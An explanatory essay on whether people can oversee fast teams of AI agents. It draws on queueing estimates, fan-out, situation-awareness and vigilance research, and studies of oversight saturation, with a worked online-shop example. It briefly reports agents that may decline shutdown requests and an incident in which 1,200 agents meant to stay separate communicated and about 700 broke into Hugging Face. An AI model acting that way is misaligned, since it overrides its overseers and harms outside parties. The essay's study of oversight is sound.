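# Human oversight of AI agents that interact faster than people can follow

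## What overseeing a team of AI agents requires

Human oversight of an AI system means a person watches what the system does and steps in when it is about to cause harm. For years the typical system produced one output at a time, such as a credit score or a suggested diagnosis, and somebody could read the output before acting on it. An AI agent gives people less opportunity to do this because it is an AI model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools such as a command line or a browser, and sees the result, sometimes for hours. Companies now run teams of agents that message each other, share files and hand off tasks faster than a person can follow.

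A human overseer is still responsible for the outcome of the agents' work, and has to notice and correct what they do wrong. Most existing arrangements for oversight date from a time when work moved at a human pace. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that present institutions are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough. It added that interactions between agents could outnumber interactions that involve people before anyone knows what makes agent interactions go well.

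### A team at work

Suppose an online shop wants to change its payment provider. An engineer describes the job to a lead agent, which splits it into forty tasks and starts a dozen helper agents. One helper rewrites the checkout page, another rewrites the refund code, and a third converts the stored customer records. The helpers take tasks from a shared list, edit the same collection of files, and message each other when one's work depends on another's. A checker, made up of automatic tests and an agent that reads each change, either sends finished work back or accepts it into the live shop. The engineer oversees the team and is responsible for all of its work, including the parts she never opened.

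Now suppose the helper on refunds posts a note telling the others that the new provider takes amounts in cents, like the old one, when it actually takes euros. Four helpers build on the note, including the one that writes the tests, so the checker passes everything. That night a customer who is due 40 euros, which the shop stores as 4,000 cents, receives 4,000 euros. Nothing in the traffic looked alarming, because the mistake was in one short factual message among several hundred.

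A lead agent that starts and manages specialised helpers is an ordinary arrangement. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends it as a good first design, but warns that people often build a team where a single agent would do better. The arrangement also works for teams too large for anyone to follow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a lead and 999 helpers that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check step by step. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and an automatic grader checked what they submitted. The run took 28.7 hours, and no researcher steered it. An earlier version of the proof took dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher giving direction.

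People shaped the 1,000-agent run before it started. They chose the 60 statements to prove, the tools, the roles of lead and helper, and a sealed workspace for each agent with no internet access. They also set up software to screen every command and file edit before it ran. Mathematical work is easier to oversee than most, though, because a proof checker can determine whether each step is right. The shop has no comparable check, since its tests are only as good as the helper that wrote them.

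### Where a person could see something or step in

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature for running teams of agents. Its manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, gives a fair idea of the opportunities for oversight that a real product offers. This section covers them in the order the shop's engineer would meet them.

The person overseeing the team has the most control before the agents start. She writes the task, and she can set the number of helpers, the model each one runs on and the tools each may use. If she doesn't set the number, the lead agent chooses it. The software does not ask her to confirm before it launches a helper, and once she has turned on the team feature, a team can form without her asking for one.

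A helper can work in a read-only mode until it has a plan, which it sends to the lead for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without any review by the lead, so nobody checks the approach at this step. The helper's later edits and commands still go through the tool's permission prompts.

While the team works, a panel lists the helpers. The engineer can open any helper's transcript, write to the helper directly, interrupt it or stop it with a keystroke, and she can view all the transcripts side by side. The messages between agents are stored in ordinary files on her machine. She can therefore read any part of the record, but while she reads one transcript, eleven others grow. When a helper finishes a task on which others depend, the software releases the dependent tasks without waiting for her, and the mistaken note about cents is passed along with the work.

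She can also write rules that run whenever a helper creates a task, completes one or is about to fall idle. A rule can reject the completion and send the helper back to work with feedback. The rules keep up with the agents because she decided in advance what they should do. She can also ask the lead to pass on a polite shutdown request, but the helper can decline it with an explanation, so the stop key is more reliable, though blunter.

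In the payment job, the overseer's last chance to intervene before money moves is after the checker accepts the work and before it reaches the live shop. She has that chance only if she has kept approval of the release for herself.

She can use any of these openings only during the intervention window, which lasts from the first visible sign of a fault until nobody can undo its harm. In the shop, the window starts when the helper posts the note and ends when the first wrong refund leaves the account.

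### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use standard terms for a person's place in an automated process. A person is in the loop when an action waits for her consent. She is on the loop when the action goes ahead unless she stops it, and out of the loop when she has no part in it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the idea already in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they contained a human. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined all three positions for weapons, distinguishing robots that fire only on a human command, robots whose operator can override them, and robots that fire with no human input.

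The shop could use any of the three. If each change waits for the engineer's click before it goes live, she is in the loop. If changes go live by themselves while she watches with a stop key at hand, she is on it. If the team works through the night while she sleeps and nothing can wake her, she is out of it. (Psychologists also speak of an out-of-the-loop problem, which is something else: people who have only watched an automated process are slower and worse at taking it over.)

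DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop these terms. His main complaint is that a person's place depends on which task counts as the loop, and it has some force for agent teams. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, since she steers and decides when to switch the system on, but she is only on it if the loop is managing speed and distance. Similarly, the shop's engineer is in the loop for the release, on the loop at best for the several hundred messages that led up to it, and out of the loop for whatever happened while she was reading something else. A company could call this whole process "human in the loop", although that is true only of the release.

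He also complains that the phrases set no standard for how much a person must contribute. Someone who approves a change without reading it is as much in the loop as someone who spends an hour on it. Both complaints are fair, but the phrases are still useful if people tie them to a single named action (who approves this refund, who could stop this message) and use them to describe a procedure, not its quality.

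Speed pushes people from being in the loop, where they approve each decision, to being on the loop, where they monitor decisions and can veto them. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that the military had to make this shift to decide at "the speed of relevance", keeping people for the key ethical decisions. A person on the loop matters only if she can act in time, and if her veto comes too late to intervene, she is out of the loop. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* argues that the pace of information and decisions will often make a suitable intervention impossible. Delays in the network and in the person's own thinking add to the risk.

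### Knowing what is going on

To use a veto well, the overseer has to know what is happening. Researchers who study aviation and other fast-changing work call this situation awareness. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, each building on the one below.

Perception, the lowest level, means taking in the relevant facts about one's surroundings. For example, the shop's engineer notices that a helper has posted a note about currency units and that four other helpers have changed files since then.

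Comprehension, the next step, is understanding what those facts mean together. She realises that the note contradicts the provider's manual, and that the tests are based on the same note, so passing them all is no evidence that the amounts are right.

The highest level is projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen soon. She foresees that tonight's refunds will go out at a hundred times the correct amount unless she stops them before then.

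A screen that shows every message as it is sent helps with perception but may not help with the other two levels. It may even harm perception if the one important message scrolls past with the rest. Endsley also treated time as part of situation awareness. A person who understands a situation has some sense of how long she has before something happens or an option expires. That sense is hard to get with an agent team, because an hour of quiet file editing and the minute before a payment run can look alike on the screen.

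Endsley distinguished awareness from decision and action. Someone can understand a situation correctly and still make a bad decision, or can make the right decision and find that the controls have no effect. A full account of oversight therefore has to cover decision and action as well as awareness.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It sets out four conditions for a person to do this reliably and treats them as jointly necessary and sufficient.

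One condition is knowledge, which they call epistemic access. The person must know enough about the situation to see the risk and pick an action that would reduce it. This includes knowing which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The engineer who spots the bad note and stops the helper that wrote it has understood the fault but misjudged the remedy, because four other helpers are still working from the note.

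Another is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer with no controls lacks it, and so does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which others ignore her objections by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line. Freezing every payment in the shop for a day would also be real but unattractive. Stopping one helper after its mistake has spread is close to a pseudo-option, because incorrect refunds still go out after the helper halts.

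Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Conflicting roles can undermine these intentions even if she means no harm. If the engineer's bonus depends on finishing the migration by Friday, she has a reason not to read certain transcripts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work, concedes that a designer may be unable to keep out people with bad or divided motives, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good motives more likely.

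Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, a person is morally responsible when they have knowledge, causal power and self-control. A manager at a firm that runs a team of agents can name an engineer as the responsible person, but if she could neither have known about a fault nor have changed the outcome, she was not responsible for it in this sense. In that case, naming her does not provide oversight, although it gives the firm someone to blame.

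Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their account has limits. It is conceptual, and in many cases researchers still need to test how particular features of a job help or harm each condition. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, so calling an overseer effective means she is effective enough for her setting, and the account leaves open how much is enough. They consider this vagueness a strength because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether one engineer can oversee twelve agents or a hundred.

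Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, from training to tiredness, and mark which of the conditions for oversight each one usually affects. Time pressure usually reduces the overseer's knowledge and causal power, and it is the only factor on the list that reduces causal power. A person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not learn enough to respond well. If an override is available for only a split second, she may not manage to press the button.

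A team of agents tightens both constraints in ways that a single fast machine does not. The engineer has more to learn about the team's work even as she catches up, so her understanding is some minutes out of date. Over the same minutes she becomes less able to fix errors, because one that she could have fixed by correcting a single note is now in the files of five helpers. Being alert, well trained and committed does not make up for this delay. Speed also weakens her self-control and good intentions, but indirectly, through fatigue and the habit of approving things without checking them.

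Two of the listed factors might help an overseer keep up. The system can let her slow its output, and a selection method can choose which outputs she reviews, so that she has fewer to read and can read them properly.

### How researchers divide the subject

In the summer of 2025, specialists from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to seek a common basis for studying oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records what they agreed on. It defines human oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risks sufficiently. It adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and sorts what can be designed to meet them into human factors such as workload and training, the technical design of the system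 and its displays, and the surrounding context, including how much time people get and how clear their duties are. On this view, training and good displays make oversight possible but do not count as oversight themselves.

The participants also distinguished human involvement by when it happens. People make some decisions at design time, before the system runs. They monitor and intervene at run time, and at inspection time they examine all or a sample of its past outputs. The human oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act applies while a system is in use, which is when people can do the least to oversee a team of agents. Much of what an overseer can achieve with such a team has to happen at design time or inspection time, as it did for the researchers who set up the 1,000-agent proof and then let it run.

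One of the seminar's working groups took up a case close to the shop's: a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles from a distance. She does not watch them continuously. A vehicle calls her when it meets a critical situation, but it makes any decision that cannot wait. Each call interrupts whatever else she was doing, so the group wanted it to include the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the call and a short list of possible actions. The group's key questions included whether the vehicle has a safe state and whether the overseer can always put it in that state. A car can often pull over, but the safe state is less obvious for an agent team halfway through changing a payment system, since stopping everything at the wrong moment could leave customers charged under one provider and recorded under the other. Somebody has to work out how to stop the team safely before it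 starts, because there will be no time to do so afterwards.

The group that discussed human factors called much of the subject "old human factors wine in a new bottle". Researchers have studied attention, workload and misplaced trust in machines for decades, mostly in settings where one person worked with one machine or a few. A team of AI agents involves more machines, and they also communicate with each other.

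## Comparing the agents' pace with what one person can follow

Before a firm assigns one person to oversee a team of agents, it can work out whether she will have enough time. It needs to know how often the agents ask for her judgement, how long she takes over each request, and how much of each hour she has free for them. The calculation doesn't measure how good her judgement will be.

### How busy the overseer would be

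Engineers who study queues use the word utilisation for the share of a worker's available time that her work takes up:

utilisation = (requests per hour × minutes per request) ÷ minutes available per hour

Suppose the online shop's payment project grows to 20 agents. Each raises six requests an hour, such as a question about the refund rules or a command that needs permission, and the engineer takes 45 seconds over each one. That makes 120 requests an hour, which would take her 90 minutes to judge. Her utilisation is 1.5 if she does nothing else, and 2.25 if meetings and her own work leave her only 40 minutes an hour for requests.

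If she is in the loop, the agents stop and wait for her consent. She clears 80 requests an hour, four per agent, so each agent works for about nine minutes and then waits about five before she gets to its request. The firm loses a third of the agents' time, but nothing goes ahead without her. If she is on the loop, the requests are only alerts about work that carries on regardless. The agents don't slow down, but 40 alerts an hour go unread, or 320 over an eight-hour day.

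Even with utilisation just below 1, she can stay behind for hours, because requests come in bursts and she can clear a backlog only in her spare time. If ten requests arrive at once, she has seven and a half minutes of extra work. At 50% utilisation, new requests keep taking half her time, so she catches up in about 15 minutes. At 95%, she needs two and a half hours.

Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait. It assumes one reviewer, requests that arrive at random and review times that vary widely around their average:

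average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 45-second reviews and a full hour available, the engineer's queue would behave like this:

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 56 | 70% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 64 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 14 minutes 15 seconds |
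| 79 | 99% | 59 minutes |

The wait more than doubles when requests rise from 72 to 76 an hour. This matters most for alerts, because she has to reach them within the intervention window. If the window is ten minutes, she reaches about one alert in four too late at 90% utilisation, and about one in eighty at 70%.

People also get worse at supervising well before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. With 16 missiles, both their performance and their situation awareness dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested expecting this decline when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Redirecting missiles is very different from reviewing refund code, so 70% is only a rough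 planning figure for agent teams, but it is more realistic than 100%. At 70%, the shop's engineer would have 42 minutes of reviewing an hour.

The result is only as accurate as its inputs. The 45 seconds should come from a trial in which the engineer had as long as she wanted, because the logs of a busy week record only the time she could spare, which may be much less than she needed. The formula also covers only what the agents ask about. The helper that told the others to use cents never raised a request, so she would have needed extra time to come across its note, which this calculation doesn't include.

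### What it costs to cut the load

The engineer could cut her work from 90 minutes an hour to 42 by letting the agents do routine things without asking, but she would have to bring requests down to 56 an hour, fewer than three per agent. Nobody would then look at the routine actions. The requests she can most safely drop are also usually the quick ones. If she drops half of the requests, and those took 20 seconds each, the other 60 take 70 seconds each on average, and she still has 70 minutes of work an hour. Running fewer agents avoids this problem, and nine would keep her just under 42 minutes, but the firm would give up more than half of the team.

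A second reviewer would bring each person's utilisation down to 75%. If the two share one queue, the average wait is about a minute. If each looks after ten agents separately, it is more than two minutes. The shared queue is faster, but each reviewer often has to review agents whose earlier work she hasn't seen. With separate queues, one reviewer may approve a note about currency units while the other approves the refund code that relies on it, and neither sees the contradiction. They can keep each other informed, but that leaves less time for reviewing.

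If she kept up by shortening her reviews, each could take only 21 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, she could read fewer than ninety words in that time, with no time left to think or look anything up. Unlike the other changes, shortening reviews needs no decision or budget. It tends to happen by itself when the queue is long, and it can lead to approval fatigue, where she approves without examining anything.

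### Fan-out

Robotics researchers started from a different question: how many robots can one person run? Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to set it going again. While one robot runs unattended, she can attend to others:

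fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra one is the robot she is dealing with at the moment.

In the shop, each agent works for 9 minutes 15 seconds and then needs 45 seconds of the engineer's time. Dividing 9.25 by 0.75 and adding one gives a fan-out of 13.3, so she can run thirteen agents. Her utilisation also reaches 1 at 13.3 agents, because both calculations count how many 45-second turns fit into ten minutes. Fan-out is therefore the number of agents that leaves her no slack, and her queue would grow without limit if requests came at random. At 70% utilisation, she can run nine agents.

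In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2005) used neglect time to predict which mixtures of robots one person could manage and how well the team would perform. Their predictions held under the assumption that the robots worked independently. Agent teams constantly break this assumption. An agent that was safe to leave for nine minutes may need attention after two because another agent has changed a file they share. Requests for help also stop arriving at random, since one bad change can make five agents ask at once. The number of pairs of agents that might affect each other grows much faster than the team, from 66 pairs among 12 agents to 190 among 20.

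The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between helpers. Before the engineer can judge a question about refunds, she has to remember what this helper was doing, what it has already changed and which other helpers depend on it. If this adds one minute to the 45 seconds, her fan-out falls from thirteen to six, and at 70% utilisation to four.

Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) measured losses of this kind with simulated drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They accounted for the time a drone waits while its operator reorients herself, deals with other drones, or hasn't yet noticed that it needs her. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mostly because of the time before the operator noticed. Even when the drones ran themselves and the operator handled only exceptions, the number fell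 by 36%. Cuts of that size would reduce the shop's thirteen agents to between four and eight.

The drones in that study were identical and independent, so it doesn't cover the added difficulty of supervising agents that depend on one another. It may also be harder to notice when an agent needs attention. A drone that needs a new target circles or drifts off course, but an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps producing tidy code. The time between an agent's requests for attention can therefore be much longer than the time it can safely be left alone.

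### What Anthropic found among its own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied these loads inside one company. They combined its personnel records with logs of agent use, calendars, internal messages and hiring scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

Agents' working hours, counted across every kind of session, overtook people's in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every human hour. That ratio excludes agents that run fully on their own. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter article about the study.

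The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word for each token, the unit of text that a model produces. The software blogger Hochstein (2026) reported the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

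The 424-hour figure overstates how much reading is needed, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody has a reason to look at. But checking a contract or a piece of code takes longer than reading it. An engineer who did nothing but read for a 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of the output. The department therefore cannot oversee its agents by reading everything, and someone has to choose what to read.

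The study's most quoted number is that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, presents it as a sign of how fast agents now move. The figure is consistent with people being the bottleneck, but it includes time after employees have gone home, so it doesn't measure how busy they are. Hochstein also points out that the researchers never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much for oversight, since a waiting agent isn't doing any damage. The share could fall because people answered faster or because agents stopped asking.

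One engineer complained that the agents made every request sound equally urgent, like small children who announce "I need my juice box opened" as urgently as a cut finger. A utilisation figure doesn't separate urgent requests from trivial ones either, because it counts them all equally. If the engineer can't tell which requests are urgent, those requests wait in the queue with the rest.

Staff responded to the load by doing more work on managing the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. People wrote specifications for runs with several agents, set agents to review other agents, and built monitors. One solution was an agent that sorted requests from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Meta-work can save a lot of attention,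 but it also takes some, because somebody has to check that the sorting agent isn't burying important requests. Meanwhile the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before, partly because the company had grown, which left less time for reviewing.

In the study, engineers later removed or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This suggests that the volume had not ruined quality, at least by that measure. But people revert faulty code only if they find the fault, and they may find fewer faults when they read less of the code.

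All of this comes from one unusual company. Anthropic builds and sells the agents it measured, and one employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Other firms probably have far fewer agents per person. The study is best read as an early case of heavy use. It also measured hours and text, so we can't tell from it how many faults got past the staff.

### Oversight saturation

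Once agents produce more work than people can examine, people change how they review it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this failure oversight saturation. The report separates the failure from the condition that leads to it, which is that agents act faster and at greater scale than people can scrutinise. A firm can be in that condition and still operate successfully.

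Reviewers can become less careful in several ways. They may trust the output too much and stop keeping up their own understanding of the task, so they miss errors. Repeated approval requests can tire them until they respond by reflex. They may then disengage, and over time they can lose the skills and knowledge that reviewing requires. At that point, giving them more time would no longer be enough.

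Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can begin long before any failure gets through. One reason is that agents are usually right, so approving a request without reading it usually does no harm. Another is that the ordinary measures of a queue improve as the reviewing gets worse, so a manager who looked only at those measures would think the problem had been solved. Suppose the shop's engineer gives up and cuts her time on each request from 45 seconds to 20. She now clears all 120 requests in 40 minutes. The backlog disappears, the agents stop waiting, and her measured utilisation drops from 150% to 67%, just inside the limit that Cummings and Guerlain suggested.

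Their main preventive measure is a capacity threshold, the maximum load each reviewer can sustain over a given period, set separately for each level of risk. To see whether reviewers are near it, a firm tracks how long cases have been in the queue, how many they approve an hour, how long they spend on each, how often they override an agent or refer a case upwards, and how many planted faults they catch. If the load goes over the threshold, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

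Most of these signals are ambiguous on their own. A falling override rate can mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking their work. Planted faults are the most direct check on attention, because the firm knows what the reviewer should have found. The report gives no number for the threshold, so each firm has to find its own, ideally by measuring careful reviews before the queue builds up.

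Adding reviewers also won't fix everything. Reid and colleagues treat illegibility as a separate failure, in which each agent's actions are logged and readable but the reasons for a decision are scattered across several agents and handoffs. Someone with time to read every log may still struggle to work out what the agents did as a team.

The report presents a framework and draws on earlier research into people and automation to describe what happens to reviewers. It doesn't measure how quickly reviewers become saturated when they oversee agent teams. Such teams were also still uncommon in mid-2026, when the researchers spoke with a selection of Australian and other industry representatives. They found few organisations deliberately connecting agents to each other, and the main exception was software development.

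### Is the limit fewer than ten?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management writer Tom Davenport (2026) argues that a human can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more than that, he writes, no person or group of people could keep track of everything the agents do, and he wants large swarms outlawed.

He offers no data for the number, and his "perhaps" suggests that he doesn't consider it exact. He bases his case on recent incidents. In one, 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Reading the messages and files at ten seconds each would have taken one person 194 hours. This is good evidence that nobody could have followed 1,200 agents by reading their traffic, but it does little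 to show whether the limit is nine, twenty or three.

The calculations above are surprisingly close to his number. Nine agents would keep the shop's engineer at 70% utilisation, and the drone study's corrections gave between four and eight. But those results depend on each agent making six requests an hour, with each request taking 45 seconds. If every agent needed her once an hour for 45 seconds, her fan-out would be 80. If each needed five minutes in every fifteen, it would be three. The number of agents is a poor measure of load by itself, and a legal limit on it would apply equally to nine agents that move money and nine that sort photographs.

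The limit also depends heavily on what "keep track" means. If it means knowing everything the agents do, ten agents is probably too many, given how little of their own agents' output Anthropic's engineers have time to read. If it means being able to catch the faults that matter, the limit can be far higher where a reliable automatic check exists. Nobody followed the thousand agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or needed to, because a proof checker tested every step. The checker did not oversee the agents' behaviour, so the researchers also sealed them off from the internet and screened their commands.

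One objection to any small limit is that agents are getting better at running their own teams. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to act as managers who decide how to delegate work and organise the agents. He now thinks he was wrong, and that AI can learn to organise work too. If so, agents will probably ask people fewer questions, and utilisation will fall. But their work won't necessarily have fewer faults. The shop's agents could divide up the payment job perfectly and still send a refund of a hundred times the right amount.

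Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that relies on agents monitoring each other, but he rejects this alternative because the paper concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to do it. That is a fair reason not to rely on it alone. His number of agents per overseer works reasonably well as a default for teams whose agents depend on one another, take actions that are hard to undo and have no dependable check besides a person. A firm that wants to give one overseer more agents should be able to show the request rate, the time a careful review takes, and the share of planted faults the overseer catches at full load.

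## Why people miss rare failures in systems that usually work

Overseers can miss a rare but important message even when they have plenty of time. Psychologists have studied such misses since the Second World War, and their experiments point to three causes. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). And once an automated system has behaved the same way for a while, they may check it less than its failures warrant (automation complacency). All three could affect the shop's engineer on the same afternoon, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

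### Long watches

During the Second World War, aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Research Council. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

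In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps and had to report when it occasionally took a double step. Noyes, in a short history of the field, writes that people typically detected fewer double steps as time went on and took longer to report the ones they did detect. Mackworth also found that shorter sessions, breaks and feedback helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

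In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews concluded that watching is demanding. They reviewed research on task types, workload, brain measures and stress, and found that people became less engaged and more distressed while they watched, especially when the task was difficult. Psychologists had long attributed the decline to boredom, thinking that watching demanded so little that people's arousal sank, but Grier et al. (2003) had linked the high workload to a shortage of mental resources, not to low arousal.

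Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare failures. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a dispute between overload theories, in which watching uses up a person's capacity to concentrate, and underload theories, in which the task fails to hold her attention. If she is overloaded she needs rest, and if she is underloaded she needs a more engaging task. Breaks help, but they provide both rest and a change, so we can't tell from their benefit which kind of theory is right.

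Watching the agents' logs is work for the engineer even during a quiet hour, and the firm has to plan for it as such even though the utilisation formula leaves it out.

### Does she see less, or report less?

A person may miss a signal because she can't tell it from the background, or because she has a faint suspicion and decides it isn't worth reporting. Psychologists call her ability to tell the two apart sensitivity, and the amount of evidence she wants before she reports something her criterion. They usually measure sensitivity with this formula:

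d′ = z(share of signals detected) − z(share of non-signals reported by mistake)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If the only change is that a watcher becomes stricter about what she reports, both shares fall and d′ stays the same.

In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that researchers had often mistaken greater caution about reporting signals for weaker perception. People raise so few false alarms in many vigilance experiments that a further drop is hard to detect. Suppose a watcher detects 93% of signals and raises one false alarm in about 740 ordinary events. If she later becomes more cautious but sees just as well, she could detect 79% of signals and raise one false alarm in about 9,300 events. An experimenter who counts 500 ordinary events in each half of the session may well record no false alarms in either half, see only that detection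 fell, and wrongly conclude that her perception got worse.

Their argument weakens some of the evidence for a loss of perception, but it doesn't show that perception never declines. A customer receives the wrong refund whatever the cause of the miss, so the argument matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the engineer noticed something odd about the note on cents and let it go, more rest may not help her much. She might speak up sooner if her manager didn't complain every time she stopped the team for nothing.

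### Rare targets

In Mackworth's test, a double step lasted only a moment. Airport screeners and radiologists have an easier task in one respect because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in front of them until they move on. We might therefore expect them to find rare targets as reliably as common ones.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, using pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each time people correctly reported no target, they gave up the next search a little sooner, until they were stopping before they would normally have found one.

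Fleck and Mitroff offered another explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, with correction | False alarms, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
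| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

People with the correction key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, nearly as many as people without it. They then corrected most of these misses without anyone telling them they had made a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the usual button.

The average correct detections and false alarms for the group without the key give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three rates, so by this measure people could tell tools from other objects equally well. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes this pattern as typical. When targets are rare, people make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which suggests that they want more evidence before they report a target and spend less time looking.

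An overseer who approves one routine command after another is in a similar position to these participants. A short delay before each command runs would let her cancel one that she realises is wrong just after approving it, but it wouldn't help with errors she doesn't notice.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result had much to do with radiology. Their participants answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Radiologists are therefore less likely to press the wrong button out of habit. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists had also found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy.

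Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed far more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old breast scans, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists in a clinic. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by every reader in the laboratory.

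A stricter criterion may not explain the whole difference. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If a stricter criterion were the only change, a drop of this size would correspond to misses rising from 12% to about 17%. But there were only 50 healthy scans, so the drop could have been chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe they are examining real patients.

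Other trained people seem to have the same trouble. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies of airport security officers and of drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. It calls the effect stubborn.

People can also miss a rare type of target even when targets in general are not rare. Players of an airport screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The shop's engineer may be good at catching the mistakes her agents make every day, such as a failed test or a badly named file, and still overlook the first one they make involving currency units.

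### Wandering minds

People may also miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

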